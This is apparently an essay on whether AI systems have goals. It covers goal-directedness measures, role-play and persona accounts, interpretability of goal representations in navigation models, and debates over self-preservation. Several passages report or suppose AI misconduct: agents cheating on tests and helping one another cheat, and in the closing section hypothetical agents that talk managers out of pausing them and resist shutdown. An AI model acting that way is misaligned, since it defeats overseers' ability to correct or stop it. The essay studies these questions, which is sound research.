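### Measuring goals by prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it chooses at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

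MEG = max E[Σ (log p(a) − log(1/k))]

where k is the number of actions available at a decision, a is the action the system takes, and p(a) is the probability that the supposed goal gave to that action. The sum covers all the system's decisions, E averages over what it actually does, and "max" means using whatever level of competence makes the predictions best.

The maximum entropy method assigns probabilities to actions by assuming as little as possible about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, the probability p(a) of an action a is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value for the goal and β is the system's competence. If β is 0, the system chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably.

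MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes there 80 per cent of the time. Different levels of competence predict its choices more or less well:

| Supposed chance of going to the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

The best score comes from supposing that the chance is 80 per cent, which gives

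0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

using natural logarithms. Supposing 95 per cent does worse because it makes the mouse's wrong turns very surprising. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most that a choice between two actions allows. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, since that is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues say one could make such scores negative.

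The measure gives odd results for the bacterium and the thermostat. Lee and McShea's bacteria make 52 of every 100 moves up the gradient, so they score only about 0.0008 per move, if each move counts equally towards the goal. But scores add up, so a thousand moves would yield about 0.8, more than the perfect mouse gets for its one choice. A thermostat that always switches the boiler correctly would score 0.69 per decision. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, which explains these results but not why people readily credit the bacterium with a goal and hesitate over the thermostat.

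The formula also does not include a system's origin. In the earlier choice between left and right, with total payment as the goal, the reward-trained system scores 0.69 if it always goes right. The imitator, which goes left 70 per cent of the time, scores 0.08, and this score is for avoiding the larger payment rather than seeking it. But a perfect imitator, which Butlin would not count as an agent, would also score 0.69.

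### Which goal the behaviour fits

If researchers don't know what a system's goal might be, they can search a range of goals for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this with agents that had to reach a target in a grid of 40 squares while avoiding a cliff. When they made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four, the score for the official goal fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agents always headed for the nearest target squares, which fits a goal of reaching only those squares.

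The search can find goals too easily, because any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation looks perfectly directed towards doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. Researchers have to score it on some effect of the text instead, such as whether a program passes its tests, and they may miss a goal they didn't think to include.

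The score also depends on the situations in which researchers observe the system. In Langosco's video game, when the coin was always at the end of the course, "get the coin" and "get to the end" predicted the agent's behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might separate true goals from spurious ones by changing the situation and seeing which goal still predicts the system's behaviour.

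Another difficulty is that a clumsy system scores lower than a skilful one even if it is doing its best. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tries to remove the effect of ability. It defines goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its ability − random result)

so that 1 means a model uses all the relevant ability it has and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's skill at measuring would allow 17, and it builds 16, its score is 0.5.

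The researchers gave eight models tasks of this kind in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, running each version 30 times. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was off by about 10 per cent. They tested the skills separately, such as measuring one block or carrying out a given plan, and used 10,000 simulations per task to work out how well each model would do if it used those skills fully.

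Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The length of the larger task doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

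These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method may still be useful because it distinguishes not trying from not being able, but it covers only the goal given in the prompt. The researchers note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model was pursuing another goal, such as brevity.

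### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of their examples adapt the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so no behaviour does better than random wandering and every mouse gets the same score. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that the score is zero and that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. That is reasonable, but it means the measure can't detect the goal of a hungry mouse searching an empty grid, or of the salmon whose stream has dried up.

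In a second example, two mice can watch each other. Each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, which depends on what the first will do. MacDermott and colleagues' method assumes there are no causal loops like this. Methods from game theory can handle some such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit now that AI agents often work in groups, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

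Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may or may not still want the cheese if it can't eat it until tomorrow. Experimenters can settle some of these questions by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but they could always ask another. The same is also true of people. A man who goes out for coffee may not be able to say whether he wants the coffee or the walk, but he certainly wants something.

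They also see a conflict between measurement and Dennett's view. If several interpretations of a system predict its behaviour equally well, then a measure based on one of them measures how well that interpretation fits rather than a property of the system. Dennett still thought the patterns these interpretations describe were real. In a 1991 article he compared them to a picture in a grid of dots, which is really there if noticing it lets someone describe the dots more briefly. Likewise, how well "it wants the cheese" predicts a mouse's movements is a fact about the mouse, even though someone had to choose which goal to test.

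Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside systems has its own problems. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks to do one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They conclude that different systems can pursue the same goal in such different ways that they share no common trace of it. This conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, because sorting points into groups is hardly pursuing a goal, and researchers who studied the activity inside one network, as with Othello-GPT, have had more success than Rajcic and Søgaard had comparing the weights of many.

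One recommendation is to put AI agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do. This would be useful for safety, but someone would still have to decide which of the agents' actions were attempts to do the same thing.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, proposes tests that combine behaviour with structure. Researchers intervene on a system to find out whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps it stable. Turning a thermostat's dial, for example, changes one part, and the room then settles at the new temperature from any starting point, so the dial evidently stores the target. Block's machine has no such part, and someone would have to rewrite its replies one by one to make them support a different conclusion. An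 intervention can therefore distinguish systems that behave identically when nobody interferes with them.

### Wanting as a physical field

Daniel McShea proposes that all goal-directed systems share a particular structure. *Machine wanting* (2013) starts from the claim that wants are physical things or events, not propositions. Logic leads only from propositions to other propositions, so logic alone can't produce a want, and a machine that did nothing but logic would never want anything.

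This is true of a proof on paper, but a running computer is also physical. Its currents cause other currents, and in a robot they cause movement. The argument shows that a description of a want isn't a want, but it leaves open whether the right physical process could take place in a computer.

McShea proposes that a goal-directed system consists of a small thing moving inside a larger field that directs it. For instance, the sound of a ship's engines surrounds a homing torpedo, so the torpedo can return to its course wherever it strays. The field explains both this persistence and the torpedo's plasticity, since the torpedo can start from anywhere within the field. The torpedo must also be able to move somewhat independently of the field, or it could never stray and return.

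*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) extends this to fields inside the body. If an experimenter cuts off a flatworm's head and tail and alters the electrical pattern in what is left, the worm can grow a head at each end. If the experimenter then cuts off both heads, two grow back, although the worm's genes haven't changed. Babcock and McShea infer that an electrical field directs the cells, which means a field can be outside the thing it guides and still be inside the animal.

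McShea thinks human wanting probably works in a similar way, with a larger neural field directing a smaller mechanism that produces behaviour. McShea and Babcock describe a man who means to clear the pine cones from his front yard. He stops for a snack, his mind wanders while he puts on his shoes, and a text message sends him off on another chore, but he eventually goes outside because the intention lasts. He doesn't want to clear the pine cones and would prefer to do other things. His intention is the net result of several competing wants.

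Many things have goals on this theory, even the marble in its bowl, and Babcock and McShea count advertising and mobile-phone signals as fields. They reply that "field" is no broader than "mechanism". That is true but doesn't help much, because nobody decides whether something wants anything by checking whether it has a mechanism.

One of Babcock and McShea's own examples raises a more specific difficulty. Dung beetles steer by the Milky Way as they roll their dung away from the pile. Babcock and McShea say that only the field, here the Milky Way, directs the beetle, while the mechanisms inside the beetle let it respond. But beetles under the same sky leave in different directions, so something in each beetle must set its course. The Milky Way helps a beetle keep to that course without giving it the goal of getting away. McShea could say that another field, in the beetle's brain, supplies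 the goal. That may be right, but the inner field would then have the role that other theories give to a desire, and McShea's theory would need a much fuller account of it.

*Machine wanting* allows that the field may be virtual, so an ordinary computer might be able to simulate wanting. In a software agent, the user's instructions stay in the model's input while the agent tries one thing after another, and they can bring it back to the task after a detour. This looks something like a small, changeable process inside a larger, steadier one. *Machine wanting* adds that goal-direction may work better when the containment is physical, which might require a new kind of hardware. But software agents already show a good deal of persistence and plasticity on ordinary chips, so these two traits don't require new hardware.

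### The dispute over "wanted"

The question became public in 2026, after reports that AI agents had cheated on tests and helped one another cheat. The mathematician Timothy Gowers argued that such incidents showed beyond reasonable doubt that AI systems could have wants. By wants, he meant "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", and he explicitly set aside felt urges. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, a blog post from October 2026, defends Gowers against the complaint that his argument treats software as human.

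Cheung points out that English has long used "want" this way. The word first meant to lack something, then to need it, and only in the 18th century to desire it. People still say that a motor wants a tune-up, or that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, without asking what the cat feels.

Cheung also distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to predict what an AI system will do, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats the system as human in every respect. Strong anthropomorphism can lead people to assume mistakenly that an AI agent won't go to great lengths over a pointless test because no human would, or that it can't want anything because it isn't human. The first mistake is probably more dangerous, because people may rely on that prediction.

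Gowers's definition is close to interpretationism, and it lets people check claims about what a system wants. Cheung says early reports of the best-known incident got the agents' motive wrong, a correction that would make little sense if "motive" were only a figure of speech.

Cheung is less convincing in arguing that a model trained with a reward wants that reward because training has made the model very good at getting it. The agent that ran past the coin had also learned from reward, but by Gowers's definition it wanted to reach the end of the course. Training is evidence about what a system wants in this sense, but only its behaviour can settle the question, preferably in situations where a system that wanted the reward would act differently from one that wanted something else.

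Jaeger could accept everything Gowers says about the agents' behaviour and still deny that they wanted anything, because he thinks only living things can want. In that case, they disagree about what to call the behaviour. They would disagree about the agents themselves if Jaeger also predicted that the agents would give up sooner or be easier to stop because they weren't alive.

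## What a system must contain to imitate wanting

Someone can agree with Gowers that an agent's behaviour fits an aim and still deny that the aim is the agent's. One reason for doing so is the argument from imitation, which goes like this:

1. A language model learns to produce text like its training text.
2. Beings with goals wrote that text, and much of it is about characters with goals.
3. A model that has learned well will therefore produce text that seems to come from something with goals, whether or not the model has any.
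4. So the goals that show in its text belong to the people or characters it copies.

The third step is sound, and it is the reason Keeling and colleagues didn't offer their game about points and pain as a test of sentience. The fourth step needs a further premise about how the copying works. A tape recorder can play back a request for a biscuit even though nothing in it corresponds to a biscuit. But an apprentice who copies a joiner has to pick up what the joiner is trying to make, because the next piece of wood will be a different length and the same cuts won't produce a door. Jaeger's term "mimicry" covers both kinds of copying. If a language model copies like the apprentice, copying goal-directed text may require something much like a goal.

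The first step leaves out reinforcement learning, but the argument is strongest for a model that has learned only from text, so such a model is the best test of it.

### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known account of chatbots as imitators. A chatbot's input begins with a passage the user doesn't see, which describes a helpful assistant and usually includes sample dialogue. The model continues the text, and the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. The user's words also become part of the text, so a user can accidentally turn the assistant into a rejected lover or a rogue AI from science fiction.

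Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure that picks each word, from the characters it produces, which they call simulacra. With a chatbot, they write, "it is role-play all the way down". In their account, a character can appear to have goals, but the simulator has none and isn't using the characters for ends of its own.

Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the guesser then has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object, because it had never settled on one. They think the chatbot's character is likewise a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

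Unlike the secret object, a goal in the prompt should stay much the same from run to run. If someone runs an agent ten times from the same request to repair a program, the runs may take different routes, but they should mostly head for a working program. Repeating a run is therefore a rough test of what is fixed. Shanahan and colleagues propose much the same test for false statements. A chatbot that is making things up will give a different answer each time, while one whose training text ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions.

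They also limit their account to models before fine-tuning, and say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the distinction between simulator and character. They add that once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, the difference between pretending to act for itself and really doing so starts to look "a little moot". A bank transfer that a chatbot makes while playing a character still moves real money.

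### Working out who is writing

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) asks what a model needs inside it to do this kind of imitation. He claims that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers a rough representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and then uses it to produce the next words. On his account, this representation affects the text much as a person's intentions affect what they say.

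He illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe every statement on one list, B-type authors believe every statement on another, and O-type authors believe both lists, even where they contradict each other. Each article is unsigned and consists of ten statements that its single author believes.

Suppose the lists are the same length and don't overlap. A statement from list A rules out a B-type author, and an O-type author had only an even chance of choosing from that list. After n statements in a row from list A, the probability that the author is A-type is

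1 / (1 + (1/2)ⁿ)

which is 67 per cent after one statement and 97 per cent after five. A good predictor has to keep track of something like this, because an A-type author will never write anything from list B, while an O-type author does so half the time.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple readout of its activity at the fifth step identified the type of author 98 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions about the lists, that is about the highest accuracy possible, since one in sixteen O-type authors begins by chance with five statements from a single list. Andreas then started the network in the average state for A-type articles, and 89 per cent of its output fitted an A-type author.

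That experiment is about beliefs, and Andreas's evidence about goals is weaker. It comes from a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised a model's share of truthful answers from about 38 per cent to 58 per cent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it to below 20 per cent. Andreas takes this as a sign that the model represents the writer's goal of telling the truth. But careful prose and correct answers tend to occur together in human writing, so the model may have followed the style without representing the writer's goal.

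Andreas doesn't conclude that a language model is an agent. The encyclopedia network can write as any of the three authors, and it contradicts itself from one article to the next. He and Shanahan could agree that the goals belong to the characters. But Andreas adds that convincing imitation requires inner states that serve some of the functions of beliefs and goals, which makes the tape recorder a poor comparison.

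### A traveller on a blocked road

Suppose a language model receives the opening of a story. Mara is walking home from market to her cottage at Kell. The road crosses the river by a stone bridge. There is a ford upstream, beyond the mill, and a path leads downstream to the sea. At the bridge, she finds a circus elephant stuck between the walls. The model has to write what she does next.

The model's training text includes travellers who climb over fallen trees, wait for floods to go down and pay tolls, but presumably none who meet an elephant wedged on a bridge. A program that copied the nearest stored sentence might have Mara climb over the elephant, or take the path to the sea because people in stories often take paths. Block's list of conversations would work only if somebody had written an entry for the elephant. In a sensible continuation, Mara goes past the mill to the ford. To produce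 that reliably, the model needs something that keeps track of where she is going, where she is, and which routes connect the two. If the ford turns out to be too deep, the model still needs the destination to choose another route.

We can check this by changing only the destination. If Mara's cottage is by the sea, the same elephant should now send her downstream. If the model's continuations follow the destination in this way through hundreds of stories, each with an obstacle the model hasn't seen before, then something in the model represents the destination and helps determine the route. A pattern of activity would be enough, without a map or a sentence about Kell.

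None of this makes Kell the model's goal. A novelist can keep track of where Mara is going without wanting to go there, and may drown her at the ford. The model may do the same. If the opening reads like a tragedy, the most likely continuation is that she never gets home, and representing her destination can help the model make her failure more convincing. Mara will still try to reach Kell, but whether she does depends on the kind of story. Getting home is her goal only within the story, as revenge is Hamlet's, and nobody actually has it.

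Suppose the same model controlled a delivery robot, which carried out each sentence as a movement and reported the result through its camera. The internal states that sent Mara to the ford would now send a real machine there. In the story, the model also wrote what happened when she arrived, but with the robot, that information would come from the camera. If the robot kept adjusting its movements until it reached Kell, it would be heading there with persistence and plasticity. On the view that present structure and behaviour are enough for having a goal, the robot and model together would have the goal of reaching Kell, although the model would be doing the same thing as before.

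When the story ends, no activity in the model tracks Kell. The weights retain a general ability to keep track of travellers, but neither the model nor anyone else is still trying to get to Kell. The robot's goal also ends when it makes its delivery. That doesn't show it never had one, since a man stops wanting to buy milk once he has bought it. But the man still has the wants that sent him to the shop, and it is much less clear that anything similar remains in the robot after its errand.

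### A compass in a model of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues built something close to the traveller in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained language models on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones.

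| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes after training on shortest routes | Valid routes after training on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The model trained on efficient routes was much worse at recovering, probably because none of its training examples went off course. Even the other model's routes implied a map full of impossible streets, so Vafa and colleagues concluded that it hadn't learned the real map.

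Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. Its illegal turns came mostly from errors in tracking its position. They also found what they call a goal compass, a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the simulated taxi typically ended up within about 18 degrees of it after 12 moves. When they removed the compass, the taxi reached 23 per cent of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94 per cent, but over 99 per cent of its turns were still legal. Removing an equally large, randomly chosen part of the activity made no difference.

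A separate pattern signals that the taxi has arrived, and adding it when the taxi was far from its destination made the model try to stop in 98 per cent of cases. Another pattern controls how directly the taxi travels. Strengthening it cut the average successful route from 3.7 times the shortest possible length to 1.3 times.

This is more than surface copying. It also shows that representing a destination isn't enough for finding another way there. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the models trained on shortest routes had a working compass too, so they could track the direction of the destination, but they had very poor maps of what lay in between.

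The result is also a problem for the fourth step of the imitation argument. A random walk has no goal, so the "destination" at the start of each training route was presumably just where the walk ended. A walk that ends in Harlem will usually contain more moves towards Harlem than away from it, so knowing the end helps to predict the turns. The model learned a compass because it improved prediction, and when generating a route, the model uses the compass to get the taxi to its destination. The model can't have copied this goal-directedness from the walkers, because they had none. One can still argue that the goal comes from whoever types in the destination, but that is a different argument.

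### Reading a goal and rewriting it

Reward-trained systems can also contain plans that researchers can alter. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments on an agent that learned Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. In levels with a shortcut, editing the agent's internal plan made the agent form and carry out a worse one.

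Evidence of this kind is harder to get from general-purpose language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes drawn in text. They trained a second program to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity. The reconstructions were imprecise, but they usually put the model and its destination within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. Many of the errors therefore look like attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map.

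Reading the map was much easier than changing what the model did with it. The researchers altered one layer of the network at the points where they had read the map, but this had no useful effect. They could shift the model's choices only by altering every layer at once. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar failure. Activity during an agent's reasoning predicted well how settled its next action was, but pushing that activity in a chosen direction produced the intended action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no more than pushing it at random. Other layers or directions might have worked. Still, a goal that can be read inside a model may have no part in steering it.

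Arghal and colleagues also found what looks like imitation interfering with the goal in the prompt. The model mostly pursued that goal, but when they put a useless key in some of the mazes, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves in those mazes were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

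### Succeeding at long tasks

AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2023 that a system can't get good at long tasks without behaving as if it wants things. Language models were then poor at long tasks and didn't seem to want much, and he regarded these as more or less the same fact. The world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long project fully in advance, so a system that finishes one must notice each obstacle, get round it and return to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. For example, people might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. He adds that the target needn't be the one that training rewarded, just as evolution favoured having children, yet people invented contraception.

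Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that a system can be good at answering the question "Which action would lead to X?" without wanting X. It may answer just as well if someone asks about Y instead. A program could complete the long task by carrying out the system's answers and asking again after every setback. By Soares's definition, the program and the system together would then want X, but the user can change what they want by changing the prompt.

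Both points seem right because they apply to different things. The loop that keeps querying the model about X is persistent and flexible in pursuing X. The model inside it is like the one that will take Mara to Kell or to the sea, depending on where her cottage is. Such wanting can be narrow. A chess program pursues checkmate however its opponent plays, but does nothing if the opponent tips over the board. Longer tasks involve more kinds of obstacles, so a system that completes them has to keep pursuing its target through a wider range of them.

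Agents have since become much better at long tasks, and the recoveries in Zhao and colleagues' data show that they keep returning to their targets. This fits Soares's argument almost by definition, since by wanting he means something close to finishing a long task despite setbacks. It is still unclear where those targets come from, but the drift that Menon and colleagues' agents inherited suggests that the text in an agent's context can supply much of its goal.

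### The chat game

Even if the user's text supplies the goal, we still need to explain why a chatbot replies at all. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) approaches this question using Dennett's intentional stance, which he chooses because it is generous in attributing mental states to machines. Like Lederman and Mahowald, he finds that the easiest way to predict a chatbot's answers is to suppose that it has beliefs, and he concludes that chatbots have a great many.

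Frankish thinks chatbots have only one basic desire. When we take the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People have needs because they must keep themselves alive, and they depend on one another's help, so they want to inform, warn and comfort each other. A chatbot has no needs that communication could meet. Frankish therefore compares it to a chess computer, whose moves make sense if we assume it wants to play chess. The chatbot wants to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player produces replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Some of its moves look like advice or warnings, but it isn't advising or warning anyone. He calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they believe a lot and want almost nothing.

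The appeal to needs is the weak part of this argument. A chess computer has no needs either, yet Frankish attributes a desire to it because that helps predict its moves. By the same reasoning, we should attribute to a chatbot any further desire that improves prediction. In Betley and colleagues' giraffe question, most models' estimates moved towards the side that sent money to a good cause. We can predict this result by supposing that the models preferred the good cause, but not by supposing only that they wanted to play the chat game, which requires truthful answers.

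Frankish says that we attribute richer desires to people because their talk is connected to many other things they do. That fairly distinguished people from the chatbots he was describing. But software agents also edit files, run programs and sometimes spend money, so by his test we now have some reason to credit them with more than a desire to chat.

### The assistant as a learned character

Mara's destination came from one story, but the helpful assistant appears in every new conversation, even when the user hasn't described it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this by extending the role-play idea. A model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, chatbot users are dealing with something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

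In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside three models. They had each model answer questions as 275 different characters, including a reviewer, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its average internal activity for each. In all three models, the characters differed most in roughly how much they resembled the usual assistant. The researchers subtracted the other characters' average activity from the assistant's to get a direction, then pushed a model's activity along it. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, one model normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After a push away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

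The researchers then pushed models that hadn't yet had any assistant training along the same direction. The models' continuations of "My job is to" shifted towards supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. The assistant therefore seems to begin as a blend of helpful people from the training text, and later training adds traits such as being an AI.

Later training makes the assistant the default, but doesn't fix it very firmly. In simulated conversations about code, the models stayed close to it. They drifted away when users were in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature, and the user's latest message was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall. Lu and colleagues could hold a model in place by setting a floor, τ, under its position:

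h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity in one layer, and v is a direction of length 1 that points towards the assistant. If the position h·v is 3 and the floor is 5, the rule adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If it is already 7, the rule changes nothing. Applying the rule to several layers at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to draw the models out of character, without making the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

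Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes other patterns of activity, which researchers can use to control narrower character traits in a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*), and InfoQ's *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) reports that these influence the model's behaviour. This suggests that the character is more than a style of writing, though it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

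If the assistant is a blend, probably nobody in the training text had its particular set of goals, so it is hard to say whom it borrowed them from. But a model's goals do seem to depend on the character it plays. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers than one playing the angel.

### When imitation stops being surface

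Imitation is more than superficial when the system must represent an end in order to imitate, and when changing that representation redirects its behavior. The taxi model meets this standard. Language models that get around new obstacles probably meet it too, at least while working on a task, but so far there is less direct evidence from inside them. Acquiring such a goal by copying doesn't make it a mere copy, since people also pick up many of their aims from others.

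To test whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character it is playing, researchers could repeat the giraffe question while the model plays a cautious accountant, a pirate and a bored teenager, without saying what any of them thinks of the two causes. If the estimates favour the good cause with every character, the preference belongs to the model, but if they do so only with the assistant, it belongs to the assistant. A preference that belonged only to the assistant would be less deeply rooted, but it would still affect where the money went, because the assistant is the character most users meet.

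## Whether trained systems should be expected to preserve themselves

A preference for staying in operation would probably cause more trouble than any other preference an AI system might act on, because people count on being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The trouble would be the same whether or not the preference amounted to real wanting. To predict whether training tends to produce such a preference, people have mostly compared training with evolution.

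### Hunger, fear and fitness

Natural selection produces survival drives because an animal that dies before breeding leaves no offspring. Every animal alive today descends from ancestors that lived long enough to breed, and it inherits much of what kept them alive.

A mouse gets hungry, freezes when a shadow passes overhead and likes warm places because mice with those tendencies had more young in the past. It doesn't inherit a wish to spread its genes. These aims are proxies for fitness, since they used to go along with leaving descendants. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the same explanation of why people chase status, sex, safety, food and friendship. A proxy can outlast its usefulness. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea but is now sometimes a row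 of hotels.

*Instrumental succession* describes reproduction as the primary terminal goal of humans. This confuses a person's goals with what explains them, since many people want food and friends but no children.

Selection favours survival only as far as it helps reproduction. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and a female praying mantis may eat her mate. So intelligence and goals alone don't explain why animals have survival drives. Anyone who expects AI systems to have such drives for evolutionary reasons has to say what in AI development removes systems that don't protect themselves, as early death does among animals.

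### Selection for useful output

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that nothing in the training of AI systems selects for self-preservation. He points out that developers keep whichever weights, network designs and training methods perform well on tasks. An organism has to maintain itself to reproduce, but a model can sit on a disk until someone copies it. Often there isn't a single entity that could survive. One product may use dozens of models, each started for a brief task, and a fleet of robots may pool what each of them learns.

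Drexler therefore expects AI systems to have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role. He accepts that they can act to preserve themselves, but attributes this to particular conditions, such as reinforcement learning, training on human text or commercial pressure. Developers can change those conditions, whereas a drive that organised the whole system would be much harder to remove.

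In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. He added that the claim that capable AI must become dangerously autonomous covers every sufficiently capable system, so showing that some designs avoid the problem is enough to refute it. This is a good reply to people who think the danger is inevitable, but it doesn't show what to expect from the systems companies actually build, which are increasingly agents that work on long tasks.

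Boudry makes a similar case in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). He argues that an evolved creature has drives that persist across situations, including a deep impulse to preserve itself, whereas a program has a narrow target that applies only within its task. His favourite example is chess programs, which play to win but have never resisted being switched off just before checkmate.

The chess program is a poor guide to software agents because it has no representation of its power plug, so it couldn't protect itself even if doing so would help it win. Boudry and Friederich themselves observe in *The Selfish Machine?* that such programs lack situational awareness, a conception of what they are and how they affect the world. They expect companies to build systems that have it, because those systems will be more powerful. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* objected that the tasks agents can complete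 are quickly getting longer, so agents with lasting goals will probably come soon.

Drexler is right that the usual training objectives don't include a system's own persistence, but training can reinforce a proxy for it without anyone intending that. Suppose that in one training run out of ten, a full disk will stop an agent's program before the job is done unless the agent notices and clears some space. An agent that does so finishes the job and earns the reward, while one that doesn't gets nothing. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen a tendency to prevent interruptions, much as natural selection strengthened hunger.

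That tendency might not extend to interruptions by users, and developers can reward agents for stopping when told to. It would also probably apply only during a task, since, as Drexler says, training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. Still, a system could learn self-preserving habits even if its objective doesn't include survival, depending on what happens in the training runs.

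### Competition and breeding

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will undergo natural selection whatever their developers intend. He took three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, similar to Artiga's, and argued that AI development meets them because systems differ, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects competing companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the most effective agents, which he thinks will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

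Here is one way this could happen. Suppose firms use AI agents to sell insurance, and a few of the agents tend to talk their managers out of pausing them. Those agents lose fewer working hours and sell slightly more, so firms base the next version on them. Nobody wanted an agent that resists pauses, but the trait spreads. If it gives an advantage of 3 per cent in each round of copying, the number of rounds it needs to go from 1 per cent of agents to half of them is

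ln 99 / ln 1.03 ≈ 155

With four new versions a year, that would take nearly 40 years, which gives people plenty of time to notice. If agents copied themselves every hour, it would take less than a week.

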